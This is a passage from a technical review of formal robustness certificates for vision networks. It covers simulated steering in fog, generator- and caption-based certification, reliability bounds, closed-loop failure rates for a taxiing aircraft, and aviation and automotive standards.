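| Arterial | Clear only | Fog | Left the lane | No |
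| Arterial | Clear only | Night | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | All four | Fog | 59 cm | No |
| Arterial | All four | Night | 30 cm | No |
| Arterial | All four | Low sun | 67 cm | Yes |

All four networks also drove safely and were certified in clear weather, but that certificate is vacuous because it compares the clear picture with itself, and the difference is always zero.

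On the highway, all the verdicts match how the networks drove, including a correct prediction that the network trained only in clear weather would cope with fog. But Ghalan and colleagues chose the average as their measure and fitted T on the highway, so the arterial is a fairer test. Four of the six verdicts there match the driving. The other two are too cautious, withholding a certificate from a network that stayed in its lane.

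Only one of the six arterial cases received a certificate. In that case, under a low sun, the car strayed 67 centimetres, the entire margin. At night the same network strayed only 30 centimetres but received no certificate. Part of the explanation is that the certificate limits how far the condition moves the steering from its clear-weather value. This network already strays 40 centimetres in clear weather, yet the limit of 0.0120 allows the condition to use the full 66.8-centimetre margin.

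Ghalan and colleagues then looked for the strength that produces the largest average error. On the highway, no single strength gave a larger error than full strength. On the arterial, however, the network trained in clear weather had an average error in fog of 0.69 times the limit at full strength but 1.01 times at s = 0.41. Under a low sun, its average error was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. A proof covering only the fully degraded pictures would have passed this network in both conditions.

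The two networks that drove cleanly without a certificate are the same network, in fog and at night. It stays within the limit at any strength that is constant along the road. It reaches 1.18 and 1.21 times the limit only when the strength varies so that every position pushes the steering the same way. Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of strengths that do this, so a more precise proof could not certify the network. CARLA's fog is uniform along a road, but real fog often comes in patches. The worst pattern is still an extreme case, because its strength can change freely between positions about 14 metres apart.

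### Problems with the average and the blend

Ghalan and colleagues attribute the car's lane departures on the arterial in fog and under a low sun to errors at intermediate strengths. However, the car drove in the full-strength conditions, where the average error was only 0.69 of the limit in fog and 0.37 under a low sun. By their measure it should have stayed in its lane, but it left on every attempted lap. Something other than the intermediate strengths must have caused these departures, and the calculation most likely missed it because it used the average error.

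The average error over a lap can be small even if the error in one place is large. Suppose a condition has no effect at 123 of the 133 positions and causes ten times the tolerable steering error at the other ten, which cover 16 seconds of driving. The average is 100/133, or 0.75 of the limit, so the network passes. By the drift formula, the car leaves its lane in less than 0.6 seconds at the first of these ten positions unless the network steers back. Errors to the left on one bend can also cancel errors to the right on another. Averaging over a few seconds of road at a time would catch these cases, but would presumably also reject more networks that drive cleanly.

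The arterial verdicts are more sensitive to T than the highway verdicts. The highway verdicts hold across a 1.7-fold range of T that includes 1.5 seconds, roughly how long drivers take to react to a surprise. The limit is proportional to 1/T², so at 1.5 seconds it would be 52% higher. On the arterial, the worst single-strength error in fog would fall from 1.01 to 0.66 of the limit, and the errors from the patterns that pushed the other network over the limit would fall from 1.18 and 1.21 to 0.78 and 0.80. Reducing T by about a hundredth of a second is enough to bring the fog error below the limit.

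A blend of clear and foggy pictures also differs from a picture of thinner fog. The fog in the earlier example lets through 61% of the light from an object 10 metres away and 8% from 50 metres. In an equal blend of that fog with clear air, the shares are 80% and 54%. Real fog that lets through 80% from 10 metres lets through only 33% from 50 metres, so the blend shows the distant road much more clearly. (These figures leave out the camera's tone curve, which adds a further difference.) Blending also misrepresents a setting sun. The simulator's low sun puts the whole arterial in the shadow of the terrain, and blending makes the road evenly half-dark, whereas a setting sun moves the edge of a shadow across it.

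The result at s = 0.41 therefore concerns images that no fog produces, and nobody has driven the car in such conditions. Ghalan and colleagues plan to test the predicted failures. Since CARLA can render thinner fog directly, they could also measure how far its images are from the nearest blend. Blending between several rendered densities, from clear to thin to thick, would approximate the fog more closely and need only a few more proofs.

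All the evidence comes from the simulator. The abandoned fog formula resembled CARLA's fog but had a very different effect on the steering. CARLA's fog may differ from real fog in the same way, and the study has no photographs of real fog to check this.

### How a generator's errors reach the certificate

A blend requires a pair of pictures for every position. A generator, which is a trained network, can instead learn from many pairs how a condition changes an image, then apply that change to an image that has no partner. It takes the original image x and a list of numbers z, called a latent code, and outputs a changed image G(x, z). Different codes produce, for example, different directions of light. The proof then covers every image that G produces from x as z varies over a chosen range.

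The three-pixel classifier shows how a proof over a learned generator can miss a real change. Suppose someone trains a shadow generator on photographs in which the darkest shadow leaves the second pixel at 0.35. The classifier's margin is at least 0.1 on every image the generator can produce, so the proof succeeds. A deeper shadow that leaves the pixel at 0.2 still changes the classifier's answer. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover this shadow because the generator was not trained on any that dark and cannot produce it.

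A generator can also produce images that no camera would take. If the classifier fails on one of them, the developer loses a certificate for no good reason. This error is easier to notice than changes that are too mild, because a failed proof may come with an image that someone can look at, while a successful proof does not.

If the difference between the generator's images and real ones has been measured, the proof can cover it with the same per-pixel allowance as for pairs of photographs. With a smallest margin of 0.1, the three-pixel certificate also covers real images that differ from some generated image by less than 0.02 in every pixel. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether 0.02 is enough.

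### Sets learned from pairs of pictures

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, proposed a way to make this measurement using pairs of pictures that the generator did not see in training, such as one scene under two kinds of lighting. For each pair, they search the permitted codes for the one whose output is closest to the second picture. The remaining distance is the approximation error. They also measure the average distance for randomly drawn codes, which shows whether real changes are typical of the generator's output or merely possible.

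For lighting, they used 1,000 scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings, and found an average approximation error of 0.006. If this is a mean squared error on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by about 0.08, or 20 of the 256 levels. That may be close enough for training a network, but it is four times the allowance in the three-pixel example. It is also an average over many pairs, so the error is larger for some real pictures, and a certificate would need a limit on the largest error.

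Wong and Kolter prove that their type of generator can produce a close match to real changed images if its training error is low enough. They acknowledge that generators may not reach this theoretical limit in practice. The theorem also does not cover types of lighting missing from the training photographs.

The permitted range of codes, like the range of an angle, has to be chosen. For twelve synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 pictures, Wong and Kolter reported results for codes up to 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 units from the centre. They chose these distances from data, so that 25%, 50% and 75% of the codes for actual corrupted pictures lie within them. Even the widest range therefore leaves out a quarter of these codes.

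Wong and Kolter certified classifiers over their sets by applying randomized smoothing to the codes, which gives a statistical guarantee. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) gives a deterministic guarantee instead. Wu and colleagues attach the generator to the front of the classifier, as Mohapatra and colleagues did with their colour formulas, and verify the two together as one network whose input is the code. Generators often end in a smooth S-shaped function, which verifiers bound loosely, so Wu and colleagues developed a method that tightens the bounds wherever they produce a false counterexample.

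The numbers below are counts of certified images out of the first 100 that each classifier got right. The verifier had up to 20 minutes for each image.

| Images | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Here δ is the largest permitted distance, in standard deviations, between the code and the average code that the generator predicts for the image. It does not correspond to a fixed number of degrees or metres of visibility, and Wu and colleagues note that the same δ can mean different things for different images and generators. δ is also small. If the code has two numbers and follows a normal distribution, only 12% of random codes lie within 0.5 standard deviations of the centre. With eight numbers, about one in 100,000 does. The certified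 images therefore all show changes close to the generator's average change for that picture, and they need not include the unchanged picture.

CIFAR-10 has no pairs of the same scene with and without fog, so the generator in this experiment learned to imitate fog added by software. A task from this research that organisers included in the annual verification competition also uses a synthetic change. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes it under the heading "Real-world distribution shifts", but the change is a slant that a simple formula can apply exactly to MNIST digits. Such tasks are reasonable for developing verifiers, but they provide no evidence that a generator captures real weather.

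Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the guarantee depends on the generator, and that the conditions of Wong and Kolter's theorem may not hold in practice. When a proof fails, they propose examining the image that caused the failure to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. They also want people to check the generator's images in general, which would help with successful proofs too.

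In one of their experiments, training a classifier on slanted digits drawn by the generator raised the certified share at δ = 0.1 from 62.4% to 86.6%. If the generator draws a change wrongly, the classifier learns the wrong change and the verifier tests it on the same one, so the certified share would rise without any gain on real pictures. Ghalan and colleagues face this risk too, because they trained and verified their networks in the same simulator. A fair check in either case requires images from another source.

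### Weather without matching pictures

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) presents GCert, a tool that uses weather generators trained on two separate sets of photographs, such as one of sunny days and one of rainy days. This avoids the need for pairs showing the same scene in good and bad weather, which are hard to collect. The generator learns to change a picture from one set's style to the other's, and a number between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the change.

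The guarantee requires the generator to have two properties. Independence means that turning up the fog changes nothing else, such as the position of a car. Continuity means that the picture changes gradually with the strength of the fog, so that all the intermediate pictures, and no others, lie between the two ends. Yuan and colleagues argue that a generator with both properties makes the certificate sound and complete. Their argument doesn't cover foggy scenes that the generator can't produce at any strength.

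A training penalty encourages continuity by pulling each intermediate image towards a weighted mixture of the two end images. Ghalan and colleagues use this blend too, so the intermediate fog probably has the same unrealistic visibility at a distance.

Yuan and colleagues checked the two properties numerically only for shifts, rotations, scaling and shear, where the right answer is known. They drew the smallest rectangle around the object in each picture and tested whether its position, size and angle changed as they should. All 10,000 continuity checks for each kind of change passed. This shows that the object moves by about the right amount, but the test doesn't check whether the pixels inside the rectangle are right. For weather, they had no correct answer to compare with, so they inspected examples by eye.

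The GCert paper also compares GCert with DeepG on rotations of up to 30 degrees. The average gap between a pixel's lower and upper limits was 0.075 for GCert and 0.120 for DeepG, and the paper concludes that GCert is more precise. DeepG's limits are guaranteed to contain every image that the rotation formula produces, while GCert's contain every image that its generator produces. GCert's limits could be narrower because they include fewer irrelevant images or because the generator leaves out some real rotations, and the comparison does not show which.

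For a network that steers a car, GCert certified the following shares of 500 road pictures:

| Weather | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5% | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| Fog | 96.2% | 75.2% | 61.7% |

A strength of 0.5 does not correspond to any particular visibility or rainfall, so these figures can't be matched to a weather forecast. They are most useful for comparing networks under the same generator. Yuan and colleagues note that their certificates do not cover changes missing from the generator's training data, and suggest training the generator further on pictures of such changes.

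### Changes described in words

Vision-language models let a user specify a change without any new pictures. Such a model converts each photograph and each caption into a vector of length 1 with many coordinates. It classifies a photograph by choosing the caption whose vector is most similar. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) certifies CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, against changes that a user describes in a caption.

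One of their examples is a photograph of gyoza, a kind of dumpling. The user supplies the captions "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The vectors of the two captions define a flat plane, and the method rotates the part of the photograph's vector that lies in this plane from the first caption towards the second. It leaves the rest of the vector alone. If φ is the angle in the plane, the difference in score between any two classes is

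m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C are constants for that photograph and pair of classes. Solving m(φ) = 0 gives the exact points at which the answer could change. On a scale from 0 (the original photograph) to 1 (the strength of the second caption), the model answers "gyoza" up to 0.77 and then "samosa".

The calculation is exact and fast, but it involves no image of a triangular gyoza. The guarantee covers a path of vectors, and it applies to photographs only if the model's image encoder maps photographs of increasingly triangular gyoza onto that path. Errors in the encoder therefore affect this certificate in the same way that errors in a generator affect a certificate based on generated images.

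To check the path, Yang and colleagues collected picture sequences in which the property gradually changes, and compared the share of each path on which the answer stays the same. For changes of viewpoint specified by a caption, the two shares differed by an average of 8.2 percentage points for photographs of cars and 26.8 points for aircraft. When they used a reference picture instead of a caption to set how far the change goes, the gap fell to 5.8 points for cars but did not shrink for aircraft. In several tests the difference was zero, which can simply mean that the answer never changed on the reference path. The check is also partly circular, because they used CLIP itself to order the real photographs.

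They allow for mismatch with a misalignment budget δ. This is the largest distance by which a real photograph's vector may differ from the path. The answer is certain to stay the same as long as

m(φ) > δ × ‖u_c − u_j‖ for every other class j,

where u_c and u_j are the caption vectors of the predicted class and class j, and the bars denote the distance between them. This is the same kind of allowance as ε in the pixel examples. However, the user chooses δ, since Yang and colleagues considered measuring it on real photographs to be outside the scope of their work.

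No certificate is possible once δ reaches 1, because vectors of length 1 can never produce a score difference larger than ‖u_c − u_j‖. The method also assumes that a photograph and its matching caption are at most δ apart. Vectors of length 1 are more than 1 apart when their cosine similarity, the model's measure of agreement, is below 0.5, so if matching pairs commonly score that low, no usable δ satisfies this assumption. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the allowance can become too cautious when the gap between images and text is large.

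Yang and colleagues tested the allowance by moving the vectors randomly within δ of the path, and the answers almost always stayed the same where the theory predicted they would. This confirms the mathematics, but it doesn't show how far real photographs lie from the path. A developer could measure this distance with pairs of photographs, by converting the second photograph into a vector and finding how far it lies from the path that starts at the first. Yang and colleagues advise against treating the results as guarantees for safety-critical use.

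## From certified images to a safety claim about a system

Someone who approves a driverless car or a landing system needs a claim about how the system performs in service, for example that it misreads the runway on fewer than one approach in a million, but a certificate is a claim about one stored image. Four conditions must hold before a collection of certificates can support a claim about the system, and each needs its own evidence.

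| What has to hold | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The certified set contains the changes that matter | Measurements of real changes, such as flight records or pairs of photographs |
| The test images represent the scenes met in use | A random sample of scenes from the operating conditions |
| The proved property is the one that safety depends on | An analysis of which wrong answers cause harm |
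| The property protects the system in closed loop | A model of the controller and the vehicle, or driving tests |

Certificates usually prove that the predicted class stays the same, a property that can be both too strict and too weak. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of traffic lights, where reading a red light as green is dangerous and the other mistakes only make the car drive worse. Suppose that, for an image of a red light over some range of brightness, the score for "red" never falls below 1.0, the score for "amber" can reach 1.2 and the score for "green" never exceeds 0.3. The usual certificate fails because "amber" might overtake "red", but we can still prove that the network never answers "green" over that range, which rules out the dangerous mistake.

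Certifying that the predicted class stays the same is not enough when safety depends on more than the class. A detector can still label an object "car" while its estimate of the car's position shifts by two metres. In the simulated steering study, Ghalan and colleagues therefore worked out how large a steering error takes the car out of its lane.

### Adding up the gaps

Call a scene certified if the network classifies its unchanged image correctly and a proof covers every change in the set. In service, the network can then give a wrong answer only if the scene is not certified or if the change that occurs lies outside the set. So

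P(wrong answer) ≤ P(scene not certified) + P(change outside the set).

If 35% of scenes have no certificate and 5% of changes fall outside the set, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 40%. This bound is valid, but too high for anyone to approve a system based on it. Counting every scene without a certificate as an error makes it this high, although the network probably gets most of them right.

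To bring the bound below one in a thousand, more than 99.9% of scenes would need a certificate. The best rotation result on 10,000 test images was 94.3%, for handwritten digits. For the runway classifier Durand and colleagues tested, only 1% of images had a certificate for rotations of up to 1 degree, so the bound would be at least 99%.

The 35% and the 5% are also estimates. Suppose they come from 1,000 test images, 350 of which lack a certificate, and 300 pairs of photographs, 15 of which show a change outside the set. With sampling error in both, the shares could be as high as 38% and 8%, and the bound rises to about 46% at 95% confidence. The conclusion about the system is therefore statistical, even if each certificate is a strict proof.

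Ordinary testing can tighten the bound. If the network is wrong on 10% of the uncertified scenes when real changes occur, these scenes contribute 3.5 percentage points instead of 35, and the total falls to 8.5%. But someone who can run that test can also test the network directly, without any proofs. If it makes 10 errors on 1,000 pictures drawn at random from service, its error rate is below 1.7% at 95% confidence.

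The certificates still add something, because a test result depends on the mix of conditions during the test. Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of pictures with mild changes and 12% of pictures with strong ones. If strong changes make up 5% of the test, the measured error rate is 1.55%. In a stormy month when they make up half of all pictures, it is 6.5%. The bound from certificates stays at 40% in both cases, as long as the certified set includes the strong changes, because the network gives the right answer for a certified scene at every strength in the set. The bound would be valuable evidence if it were lower.

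### A new scene has no certificate

A certificate covers only transformations of its own starting image, and a camera in service almost never takes a picture that was in the test set. The only test result that can be applied to the system in service is the share of scenes certified, and only if the test scenes came from the same distribution as the scenes in service.

A thousand frames from ten drives do not meet this condition very well. Neighbouring frames show the same road in the same light, so for some purposes the sample contains ten observations rather than a thousand. If one drive in ten takes place in heavy rain, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten test drives did.

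A system could instead try to certify each picture as it arrives. Super-DeepG needed 1.90 seconds to certify a small CIFAR-10 picture, and a camera running at 30 frames per second would take 57 more in that time. Even if certification becomes faster, it would show only that the system's answer stays the same under the certified transformations. Checking that the answer is right requires a label, and pictures taken in service don't have one.

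### Weighting scenes by how often they occur

Engineers who assess ordinary software often use an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in service. Zhao and colleagues combine such a profile with robustness measurements to estimate the probability that a classifier gets the next input wrong. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m.

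Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the share of inputs in that cell that the network misclassifies. The paper estimates Op_i by fitting a smooth density to collected data, and λ_i by running the network on random inputs from the cell.

The cells have to be small enough that everything in a cell has the same correct label. Zhao and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that, in common image collections, pictures of different classes are at least some minimum distance apart. They measure this distance in their data and make the cells smaller than it.

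The method was tested on points in a square, which stand in for real inputs, and on two image datasets. The middle column of results weights every cell equally.

| Data | Ordinary test error | Error over cells, equal weights | Error over cells, weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

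For the points, the weighted figure is higher than the unweighted one because most inputs fall near the border between the classes, where the network makes its mistakes. For the images, the errors over cells are higher than the ordinary test error because the random inputs include pixel changes that these networks handle badly. Weighting by the profile still reduces the MNIST figure to a third of the unweighted one.

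The image results are rougher than those for the points. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so Zhao and colleagues used a second network to compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers. They then evaluated only the most frequent cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the speeds they report, this takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. They give no confidence limits for the image results.

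They propose evaluating enough cells to cover, say, 99% of the profile and assuming that the network is always wrong in the rest. If the error in the evaluated cells is 0.2%, the total error is about 1.2%, most of which comes from the unevaluated cells.

A proof can replace random sampling within a cell. If it covers only part of the cell, a cautious assessor can count that part as safe and the rest as wrong. This works badly when pixels change independently. Suppose the proof allows each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit to vary over 90% of the cell's width. The proved region then fills 0.9⁷⁸⁴ of the cell, or about 10⁻³⁶, so the assessor has to count practically the whole cell as wrong.

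Certificates for image transformations do much better here, because a transformation has few parameters. If the cell contains one scene at every roll angle from −10 to 10 degrees, a proof for ±8 degrees covers 80% of it when all angles are equally likely. If roll is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, the proof covers 96.7% of the rolls within ±10. Partial proofs can therefore contribute to such a calculation, though none of the studies described here has carried one out.

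Zhao and colleagues sampled pixel changes uniformly inside each cell, though they acknowledge that real variation, such as a change in lighting, has its own distribution. Two other assumptions matter more. The method assumes that the collected data represent the images the system will receive in use, although developers often collect equal numbers of each class. It also treats the network's majority answer as the correct label in any cell without a labelled picture. If the network consistently misreads an unusual kind of truck in such a cell, the calculation records no error. Zhao and colleagues accept that this second assumption is strong and suggest paying people to label these regions.

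In Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, many of the same researchers connect the estimate to a whole vehicle. They start from a list of hazards and use fault trees, diagrams of which failures must combine to cause an accident, to work out how reliable each component must be. Suppose that a collision requires both the camera network and a radar to miss an obstacle, that the target is one collision per million obstacles, and that the radar misses one in a thousand. If the two fail independently, the network may also miss one in a thousand. But heavy rain could impair both at once, and the network would then have to miss far fewer.

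Dong and colleagues suggest judging the overall target against human performance or existing systems that don't use machine learning. They tried the approach on simulated underwater vehicles and physical ground vehicles.

### Light, dark and the closed loop

The error rate per image does not determine how often a vehicle fails, because a controller may recover from one mistake but not from several in a row. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) calculate the failure rate of a whole system from measurements of its neural network in different conditions.

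Watson and colleagues' main example is TaxiNet, a network used in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. It estimates from a picture how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. They sorted the distances into five bands and the headings into three, giving 15 possible states, and divided Boeing's pictures into bright and dark. The heading estimate was right for 91.25% of the bright pictures and 53.87% of the dark ones. Among the dark pictures where the aircraft was near the line and pointing along it, the network classified 499 correctly but classified 621 others as showing the aircraft turned to one side.

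For each state and lighting condition, these counts give the probability of every possible estimate. The controller converts an estimate into a steering command, and the aircraft's equations of motion convert the command into the next state. Combining these steps gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, including a failure state that the aircraft cannot leave. The aircraft enters the failure state if it is more than 8 metres from the line or turned by more than 35 degrees.

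Watson and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a system that has only two ordinary states. During one stretch of operation, a system that starts in state 1 fails with probability 0.2, stays in state 1 with probability 0.6 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.2. From state 2, it fails with probability 0.1, moves to state 1 with probability 0.2 and stays with probability 0.7. Over two stretches, a system that starts in state 1 therefore fails with probability

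0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The same calculation for TaxiNet, over two stretches of 20 steps each, gives the following worst-case probabilities of failure. The two columns assume different starting regions, each containing the aircraft with a probability of at least 90%.

| Lighting | Starts on the line, pointing along it | Starts near the line |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
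| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| Bright and dark pictures pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% |

The last row pools pictures taken in different lighting. Its figure of 30.7% is ten times the true figure for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. Certified accuracy could be misleading in the same way if a test set mixes conditions.

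When the order of the lighting conditions is unknown in advance, Watson and colleagues compute an upper bound ε on the probability of failure in any one stretch. The probability of failure within k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. This bound holds only if the aircraft starts each stretch in a suitable range of states, which their method checks. For any mixture of bright and dark, they found ε = 0.306, so the bound is 52% after two stretches and 84% after five. Even for an all-bright run with ε = 0.01, the bound reaches 63% after 100 stretches.

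They advise readers to treat the absolute numbers with caution because the models are very simplified. The comparisons are more useful. In a second example, a simulated model racing car with a laser scanner crashed or ran out of time with a probability of up to 6.9% over four right turns and up to 33.8% over four left turns. A designer could use such results to decide where to operate a system and what to improve.

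The calculation assumes that the state and the lighting determine the probabilities of the network's estimates, and that each estimate is drawn independently. Real errors often persist because successive images are nearly identical. If an aircraft leaves the taxiway only after ten wrong estimates in a row, and each estimate is wrong 10% of the time, independent errors would make it leave once in ten billion attempts. If a skid mark that looks like the centreline causes all ten errors, the aircraft could leave the taxiway once in ten attempts.

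Watson and colleagues prove results about the controller and the vehicle. They do not verify the network itself, and their evidence about it comes from counting its errors. They explain that network verification works only for networks of modest size and that realistic sensors are hard to model.

### Checking the model in a new environment

Error counts from one airport may be wrong for another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a three-step way to check this.

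They first measure the network's estimates in each state, as Watson and colleagues do, but record a range for each probability instead of a single number. For example, if the network makes a particular error in 10 out of 200 trials, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 9%. A program then computes the system's lowest probability of success when each error rate can be anywhere in its range.

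Finally, they collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely the error rates there are to lie within the ranges too. This gives a guarantee such as "with 70% confidence, the system succeeds at least 60% of the time". The guarantee weakens gradually as the new environment becomes less like the old one.

The test used a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting a wall. The agent knows its own position, but its estimate of the target's position is noisy. In four trials in an unchanged environment, the confidence was between 65% and 78%. The guaranteed success rate was 58%, although the agent succeeded on every run. If we treat the confidence as applying to the whole system, we have to multiply the two numbers, which lowers the guaranteed success rate to between 38% and 45%.

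In ten environments with a large constant error in the estimates, the agent succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs. The confidence was zero in all ten, so the method flagged every one. These were easy cases, however. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, where an early warning would be most useful, because they couldn't tell whether those environments belonged inside or outside the model.

The reported confidence figures also carry a weaker guarantee than the theorem gives. The theorem applies to the most cautious version of the method, which uses the lowest confidence of any state. Some states have so little data that this value is almost always very low, so Peper and colleagues report the median over all states instead. Up to half of the states may have lower confidence than the median, and these could include the dangerous ones.

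In the second test, a simulated car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, and a network estimates its position from noisy camera images. The guaranteed success rate was 99.91% from two starting points, but both were close to the goal, with the car moving at or near top speed. From the farther one, a car that kept its speed would reach the goal in about four of the 200 steps allowed. Peper and colleagues list the size of the models as their main limitation and plan to work on drone racing and aircraft landing.

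Neither this method nor that of Watson and colleagues uses certificates for image transformations, but a certificate could help with the check on new data. If engineers can show that the new environment differs from the old one only by a change inside the certified set, the network gives the same answers in both for certified scenes, and engineers don't need to count errors again for those scenes.

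### Standards and regulators

Safety engineers can already use robustness evidence in AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a process that provides argument patterns for developers to fill in with their own evidence. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes how the patterns apply to a neural network in a larger system. The developer argues separately that the data are appropriate, that the design and training are sound, and that tests verify the result. Robustness is part of the design argument, along with correctness and verifiability, so even a perfect set of certificates would support only part of the safety argument.

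Ghalan and colleagues distinguish the main standards for road vehicles by the problems they address. ISO 26262 covers component failures that engineers can list beforehand. ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned, such as a camera network that works as designed but misses a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the safety argument to AI components, and UL 4600 extends it to autonomous products as a whole. Ghalan and colleagues see a common difficulty in that the networks that drive best are the hardest to break down into a list of possible failures.

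Certificates fit most naturally under ISO 21448 (2022), which has developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and try to reduce both the known and the unknown hazards. For the scenes in the test set, a certificate can show how a model behaves across an untested range of brightness, but it cannot reveal a hazard that nobody has described with a formula.

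The third edition of UL 4600 came out in 2023, and ISO/PAS 8800 came out in 2024. UL 4600 requires a safety case but leaves developers to choose the evidence. Neither document sets a minimum certified accuracy for a network.

The international standard closest to this subject, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), gives guidance on selecting and applying formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Engineers still have to decide which property to prove and over which range, and those decisions determine whether the result is relevant to a real camera.

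The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. Under this guidance, an applicant defines the operating conditions of the learned component, shows that the data represent them, and verifies that the trained model is stable across those conditions and robust in adverse ones. The applicant checks the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware, since rounding can change a network's outputs. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness.

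The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap on AI safety assurance is more general. It sets out principles, such as starting with low-risk uses and treating systems that stop learning before deployment differently from those that continue to learn, but contains no numerical requirement for robustness.

Durand and colleagues write that regulated industries require formal robustness guarantees before they adopt vision networks. The guidance described here is less strict. It requires evidence of robustness, which developers can provide with formal methods or in other ways.

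### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a much larger role for proof. They combine a world model, which describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. A certificate for an image transformation has the same structure on a small scale. Its world model is the formula for the transformation, and its specification is that the answer stays the same.

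In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that such proofs are about the model and not the world. He doubts that anyone can model complex physical systems, or measure their starting conditions, precisely enough for strong guarantees. The fog formula that failed in the steering study illustrates his concern.

One reply is that the model doesn't have to be exact if someone measures its error, for example with the pairs of photographs described earlier. The guarantee then becomes a probability, which Dickson's objection allows for. Dalrymple and colleagues' programme depends on extending this method to surroundings far more complicated than a runway, and the results on fog and viewpoint give little reason to expect that to be easy.

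Other critics think that proving worst-case robustness is the wrong goal. Dong and colleagues, following earlier work, argue that ruling out every error is "neither necessary nor realistically achievable", and that a sufficiently small probability of error is enough. In their view, a network that fails at one roll angle in a million is acceptable, even though it cannot be certified for the full range of angles.

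This argument is persuasive for random changes whose frequencies are known. It is weaker against an attacker, who will look for the one bad angle, and in closed loop, where a vehicle can stay at the bad angle for several seconds.

Statistical evidence can also require an impractical amount of driving. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation for a motorway system with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. Showing an improvement on that rate at the usual 5% significance level would take about 6.62 billion kilometres of test driving, or 126 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 60 km/h. Advocates of proof often use such figures, but the 40% example shows that certificates can't yet provide the missing evidence. Fault trees partly address the problem because several independent components can each meet a modest target that engineers can test.

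In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend the older kind of certification, against limited changes to each pixel. They argue that resistance to tiny pixel changes is a minimum requirement where security matters, and that a proof ends the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others soon break it. They also dispute that accuracy and certifiability are fundamentally in conflict.

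In the TinyImageNet results, the network trained for certification had lower accuracy and fewer certified photographs than the other network. These are large losses, but they don't make the conflict fundamental. Mangal's argument about attackers also applies only partly to fog and turbulence, which don't search for a network's weak points.

A practical advantage of a certificate is that an independent assessor can repeat the calculation without a vehicle or a test track. The assessor needs the network's weights, as Ghalan and colleagues note of their method, and the result applies only to those weights. If a manufacturer retrains the network every month, someone has to recompute the certificates each time, but the measurements of real fog, light and movement remain valid as long as the camera and the operating conditions stay the same.
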